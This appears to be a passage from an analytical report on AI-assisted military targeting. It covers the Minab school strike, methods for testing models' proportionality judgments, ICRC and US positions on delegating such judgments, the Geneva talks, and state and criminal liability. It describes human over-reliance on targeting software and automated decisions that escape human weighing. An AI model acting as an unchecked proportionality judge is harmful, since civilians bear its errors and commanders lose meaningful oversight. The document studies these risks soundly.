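One of the American strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to Newsweek. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

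Palantir could be right that the program did not malfunction, and the officials could also be right that people relied on it too much. Software can work as its developers intended and still pass on an outdated record of what a building is for. A reviewer who trusts that record may then ignore a warning that contradicts it.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A human decision is consistent with every explanation of the disaster, so it tells us very little about the cause. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

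Minab may not be evidence about proportionality. A working school is not a military objective, so if the planners aimed at the building because of an old record, they misclassified it and had no lawful target to weigh the children against. If they were aiming at something next to it, they misestimated the civilian harm. Either error could also happen at a bridge, for example if the database predates a clinic that has opened beside it. In either case, even a model that compared harm and advantage perfectly would have started from the wrong facts.

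Hudson objects that the Pentagon is speeding up the process of turning data into strikes without any rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. An audit of Minab could compare what the software displayed with what the reviewers knew and how long they spent on the review. Without that comparison, outsiders cannot tell whether the remedy is better data, slower reviews or different software.

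### Designing a fair test

Proportionality judgments can't be graded like an ordinary exam because they have no agreed answers, but testers can check a model's estimates of deaths, repair times and supply shortfalls against what happened. They should score these estimates separately from how the model weighs harm. Otherwise, a model that predicts badly but weighs harm sensibly could get the same score as one that predicts well but weighs harm badly.

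Testers can test the comparison itself by changing one fact at a time, as they could with the B1 and Litani strikes. The changes below start from the night strike on the invented bridge, with 8 expected deaths and an offensive due on day 3.

| Change to the file | What a sound assessment should do |
|---|---|
| The strike moves to the morning, with 21 expected deaths | Become less favourable |
| The other route can now carry all 400 tonnes | Become much less favourable |
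| A second hospital opens on the town's side of the river | Become more favourable |
| The two states swap names | Stay the same |
| Someone rewords the file without changing a fact | Stay the same |
| The date of the offensive is missing | Ask for it, or give a verdict that depends on it |

The model should rate each strike from 0 to 100 as well as answer yes or no, because a change in its judgment can matter even if the verdict stays the same. Testers should also run every version several times. Abboud and colleagues compared their results with those for invented countries and reworded prompts. Without these comparisons, they could have mistaken ordinary inconsistency for bias.

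A large panel of people should judge the same files as the model, without seeing its answers or each other's. If 60 of 100 panellists approve the night strike and 40 refuse, many of them will agree with the model whichever way it decides, so testers learn little from its decision. If 98 refuse another strike and the model approves it, the disagreement needs an explanation.

Testers could also ask the model what share of the panel would approve each strike, and check its answer against the actual split. A model that predicts 60 per cent for the night strike and 2 per cent for the other can at least identify which cases are contested, and it could send those to a senior commander.

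The choice of panellists will affect the result. American officers tolerated more civilian deaths than Israeli officers did, so a test that used a panel from one army would reflect that army's standards. Even a nearly unanimous verdict could be wrong, since officers from every country may undervalue enemy civilians. The panel should also include human rights lawyers and people who have lived through bombing, and the testers should publish each group's answers separately.

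*Judge AI* (2026) offers a useful way to examine the reasons behind decisions. Judges, law students and a GPT model decided the same war-crimes appeal and explained their decisions. One judge and one student both upheld the conviction, but the judge relied mainly on an earlier panel's research, while the student also argued from the wording of the statute. Two assessors might likewise approve the night strike on the bridge, one because the offensive is imminent and the other because they forgot the ambulances. A test that recorded only their verdicts would give them the same score.

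Testers can also check whether a model's stated reasons drive its decisions. If the stated reason for approving the strike is the offensive, they can remove the offensive from the scenario and run the model again. If the model still approves the strike with equal confidence, the offensive did not drive its original decision.

The test cases should be new to the model, which may have read about the Kerch bridge or the B1 and could repeat a commentator's opinion without assessing anything. Li and colleagues sensibly discarded scenarios that the models seemed to remember. The test should also include far more than 136 cases. A model that made no serious mistakes in 136 cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 2.2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. On a day with 1,000 targets, that rate would mean about 22 serious mistakes.

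Since armies say that people will stay in charge, the test must include people using the software. An army could randomly assign staff to work without it, with its separate estimates, or with the estimates and a verdict. Some files would contain planted faults, such as an old traffic count or a missing hospital, and the time limit would vary from 20 seconds to an hour. The army could then count how many bad strikes each group stopped and how many defensible ones it gave up. If staff who saw a verdict missed more planted faults than those who saw only the estimates, the army should remove the verdict, even if the model did well when tested alone.

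## What law and military policy allow a commander to delegate

Even if a model passed that test, and staff who saw its verdicts caught more planted faults than staff who did not, a commander might not be allowed to leave the judgment to it. No treaty in force settles whether a machine may assess proportionality, so lawyers argue from rules that states wrote with people in mind.

### Who has to determine that an attack is lawful

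The ICRC holds that only people can make proportionality judgments. It reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can apply the law only through human decisions, and that Article 57 addresses some of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It concludes that commanders and combatants must determine for themselves whether their attacks are lawful, and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes".

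The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, which would presumably include counting trucks or predicting how long a repair will take. A person must then decide whether the bridge is a military objective, whether the harm would be excessive, and whether the software was good enough to rely on for this attack. A commander who doesn't know that the casualty estimate leaves out ambulance patients can't properly make that last decision.

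In a joint statement at the UN in 2022, 70 states stressed the need for human "control, judgment and involvement" in the use of weapons. In 2019, a group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, affirmed that "human judgement is essential" if the use of autonomous weapons is to comply with the law. That statement doesn't specify when the person must judge, or how much they must know.

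The rival view, which can be called the reliance view, is that the legal questions are whether the attack was lawful and whether the commander relied reasonably on the available tools. One version is Jensen's reading of the rules on precautions, under which a machine may eventually carry out the analysis. The best textual argument for the reliance view is that the Protocol prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm but does not prescribe how anyone must form that expectation. Commanders already act on engineers' estimates that they could not reproduce. On this view, Article 57 identifies who is bound, much as a tax law identifies who must file a return, and taxpayers may use software as long as they answer for the result.

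The comparison with tax software works well for estimates of deaths and repair times, but badly for judging whether harm is "excessive". It is reasonable to rely on a tool only if there is evidence that it is reliable. Someone can check tax software against the correct total for a return, but such evidence is hard to get for judgments that have no agreed answers.

Supporters of the reliance view can also point to mines. Anti-vehicle mines do not assess their targets, yet the law does not ban them outright. The ICRC also regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, but it draws a different lesson from their history. In 1907, states required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. Later rules on landmines added fencing, monitoring and limits on how long the mines stay active. Most states then decided that these measures were not enough for mines triggered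 by people, and banned those mines in 1997. The law can therefore tolerate a weapon that makes no judgment, but states found the general rules too weak to control mines.

### One bridge, and any train on the line

The two views usually lead to the same answer about an attack on one named bridge. They differ when nobody has weighed the particular strike. The table covers only attacks that would otherwise be lawful.

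| Order | The ICRC's view | The reliance view |
|---|---|---|
| Strike this bridge, after a commander has weighed harm against advantage | Permitted | Permitted |
| Strike this bridge, because software rated the attack proportionate and nobody else weighed it | Not permitted | Permitted if relying on the software was reasonable |
| Strike any military train on this line, which also carries passengers | Very hard to justify | Permitted only if the software can reliably identify military trains and keep the harm within lawful limits |
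| Strike any train on this line, which only the army uses and where no civilians live nearby | Possibly permitted now, but not under the treaty the ICRC proposes | Permitted |

An order to strike any train on a line with passenger services would be unlawful on both views, since it would not distinguish civilian trains from military ones.

The last row depends on the difference between existing law and the treaty the ICRC proposes. The ICRC thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, to comply with existing law when using autonomous weapons against targets that are not military by nature, such as an ordinary locomotive. A commander who controls all access to a line might manage it, but the treaty would remove that option. It would also confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, which would rule out their use on most working railways. The ICRC concedes that states disagree about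 which limits existing law already imposes, and gives this as a reason for writing new rules.

In the third row, much depends on what counts as reliable. Suppose that software mistakes 1 passenger train in 100 for a military one, and that 30 passenger trains pass while the drone is waiting. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ = about 26 per cent

Software that correctly identifies 99 per cent of passenger trains has about a one in four chance of wrongly selecting at least one as a target on this patrol. On a night when only one passenger train runs, the chance is 1 per cent. A commander who relies on the software has to know the timetable as well as the error rate, because relying on it may be reasonable on one line and reckless on another.

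The ICRC would ask for more than an error rate. It argues that a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is already illegal, because using it amounts to firing blind. It also doubts that commanders could reasonably anticipate the effects of complex swarms whose behaviour they know only as a set of probabilities. A supporter of the reliance view could answer that armies also know much about ordinary bombs only as probabilities, including how far they are likely to miss. That reply is fair if the weapon was tested in conditions like those where it will be used. But an enemy that paints its troop carriages to look like a commuter train might change a classifier's error rate, though not a bomb's miss distance.

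### What American policy requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate without manual control. They must make these decisions with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

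American policy still leaves the commander responsible for judging proportionality, but allows that judgment to be made when the weapon is deployed. The ICRC also thinks the user of an autonomous weapon has to make the judgment then. The two positions differ on how much the commander must know at that moment. The ICRC wants every possible strike assessed, while the directive calls for an "appropriate" level of judgment, a term that Just Security notes has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment.

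The directive is more specific about who must approve a weapon. A drone that can attack only a bridge an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and needs no special approval from senior officials. The same category includes weapons that attack a "specific target group" an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. The Pentagon has not specified how narrow a group must be, but an ammunition train that reconnaissance saw leaving a depot at six o'clock would probably qualify, while "any train on this line" probably would not.

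An American drone that hunted for trains would therefore probably need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and another such approval before the military fielded it. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles, but attacking a railway is not local defence. A drone approved for attacking radars would need a new review before the army could use it on locomotives, because the target would have changed substantially. The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. These rules would catch many badly designed weapons, but officials approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it, so they cannot know who will be on a particular train.

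The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that the United States does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security interprets the directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no reports to the contrary. Both can be right, because a weapon that needs approval is not banned, but it is not authorised until that approval is given.

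The policy may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires an update to the directive within 90 days and a yearly review so that the policy keeps pace with AI. The deadline passed in September, and no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command, but it does not mention proportionality.

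Congress might write some of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and make the Pentagon design and use autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down. A drone that keeps searching for trains after jamming has cut its link seems unlikely to meet these requirements. One that aborted whenever it lost contact could perhaps comply, but it would lose much of the military benefit of autonomy. The House committee's version is less detailed and mainly tells the Pentagon to update its own directive. In the summer, the Arms Control Association thought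 it uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

None of these American rules clearly covers software at a headquarters that proposes targets or rates attacks. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and a Just Security article says it is unclear where AI agents that plan operations would fall. The ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons also excludes decision-support systems. Yet software is most likely to produce a proportionality judgment at a headquarters, which can hold the plan, the traffic data and the hospital records. Article 57 still binds the officer who acts on that judgment, but the detailed requirements for design, testing and approval were written for weapon systems such as drones.

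### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than ten years. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's group of experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for an international instrument. The Review Conference in November then had to decide whether to start negotiating a binding text.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so the United States, Russia and other major military powers could block one, although most participating governments thought existing law was not designed for automated targeting. The 128 member states instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

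The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The ICRC also believes that existing law governs them, but derives strict limits from it. Even when governments agree that the law applies, they may disagree about whether it lets a commander send a drone after any train on a line, which leaves the commander without clear guidance.

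Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' headline is *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting one or being open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it, and Ziegler (2026) was also unimpressed in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

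The Swiss assessment is defensible, since the experts now have a mandate to draft a text. But that process cannot produce anything binding before the end of 2028, and the states that blocked a treaty mandate this year can block a protocol then. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did with anti-personnel mines, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. For the next few years at least, existing rules and national policy will set a commander's limits.

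### When the state has to answer

If a strike based on a machine's assessment was disproportionate, the attacking state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and may have to pay compensation. Launching a drone is such an act, so the state can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the drone chose the target. Nobody has to prove that an officer meant to break the law.

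A claimant still has to show that the state broke a rule. If software fails in a way that no reasonable test or check would have revealed, the attacker may not have been able to expect the harm. The state would have a much weaker defence if the software had made the same mistake in trials. States party to the Protocol must also review the legality of new weapons under Article 36, and the ICRC holds that they must repeat the review if machine learning changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets. A state that skipped the review or let it become outdated would commit a separate breach.

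Finding a court to hear the claim is harder. The International Court of Justice can hear a claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form, and claims commissions like the one for Eritrea and Ethiopia usually need an agreement after the war. A state can therefore be clearly responsible for destroying a bridge and never pay compensation.

### When the commander has to answer

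Criminal liability is narrower. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause incidental harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage expected. The crime is launching the attack, so the prosecution has to prove what the commander knew at that time.

Because an attack is a crime only if the expected harm is clearly excessive, some attacks break the proportionality rule without being crimes. If reasonable people would put the limit for the hypothetical bridge between 3 and 30 civilian deaths, an attack expected to kill 35 is probably unlawful, but a court might hesitate to call it clearly excessive, though it would not hesitate if the expected toll were 300.

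Suppose 300 displaced people are camping under the bridge, but the software estimates 8 deaths because its images are a month old. A commander who believes this estimate and does not know about the camp has probably not committed this crime, even if that morning's drone video showed the tents and nobody watched it. The state may well have broken the law, because Article 57 requires feasible checks and watching an available video is feasible. A commander who had seen the tents could not use the software's estimate as a defence.

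Software that judges proportionality could make a commander harder to convict. Suppose the screen correctly shows 300 expected deaths and describes the attack as proportionate, and the commander approves it without thinking further. A footnote on this offence in the court's Elements of Crimes, which judges use to interpret the statute, requires the perpetrator to have made the value judgment about excessiveness. Judges then evaluate that judgment using the information the perpetrator had. A defence lawyer could read the footnote literally and argue that the commander never made the judgment because the software did. Judges would probably resist this, and could infer from the approval that the commander had accepted 300 deaths in order to attack the bridge. Still, it would be perverse if a commander who left software to weigh the deaths against the military advantage were harder to convict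 than one who weighed them badly. This is a better reason for requiring a person to make the comparison than any claim about what machines cannot do.

The statute also leaves a gap where a commander knows only that there is a risk. Under Article 30, knowing about a consequence means being aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who sends out the drone with a 26 per cent chance of mistaking a passenger train for a military one is aware of a serious risk, but probably does not have that knowledge. But if the order is to strike any train and nearly all the trains carry passengers, the commander knows that civilians will be hit. The more natural charge is then attacking civilians, which no military advantage excuses.

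Prosecutors sometimes use command responsibility against senior officers. This doctrine can make commanders liable for crimes they should have known their forces were committing. It requires that a subordinate committed a crime, which a drone can't do, so it does not extend easily to a commander who failed to control one. Just Security notes similar uncertainty about the commander's responsibility in its example of the swarm and the scattered tanks, if the swarm strikes unlawfully.

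Developers are further from the attack than the commander. A programmer who deliberately hid civilian deaths from the estimate could perhaps be guilty of aiding a crime, but one who carelessly left out a hospital almost certainly would not be. In practice, a prosecutor would look at the commander first, but a commander who carelessly believed the software's estimate would often have a good defence. National military law can punish negligence that the Rome Statute does not reach, if the army chooses to use it.

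In the United States, that choice would rest largely with the military. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, report that the June memorandum makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. But the passage that names commanders is mostly about free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, and it provides no procedure for investigating an unlawful strike.

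The International Criminal Court can act only in some wars. The United States, Russia, Israel and Iran are not members. The court can, however, try Russians for crimes committed in Ukraine, which is a member. In March 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive, even where an installation might have been a military objective. So prosecutors can bring a case about dual-use infrastructure without an agreed ratio of deaths to military gain, at least when the harm is very large and the campaign lasts for months.

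A case over a single strike based on a machine's assessment would be much harder to prove, because it could depend on what the screen showed and what the commander already knew. The Senate committee's bill would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. A drone that explodes on impact would have to store its record elsewhere. For software at a headquarters, the record would need to include the estimates, their dates and any warnings the commander dismissed.
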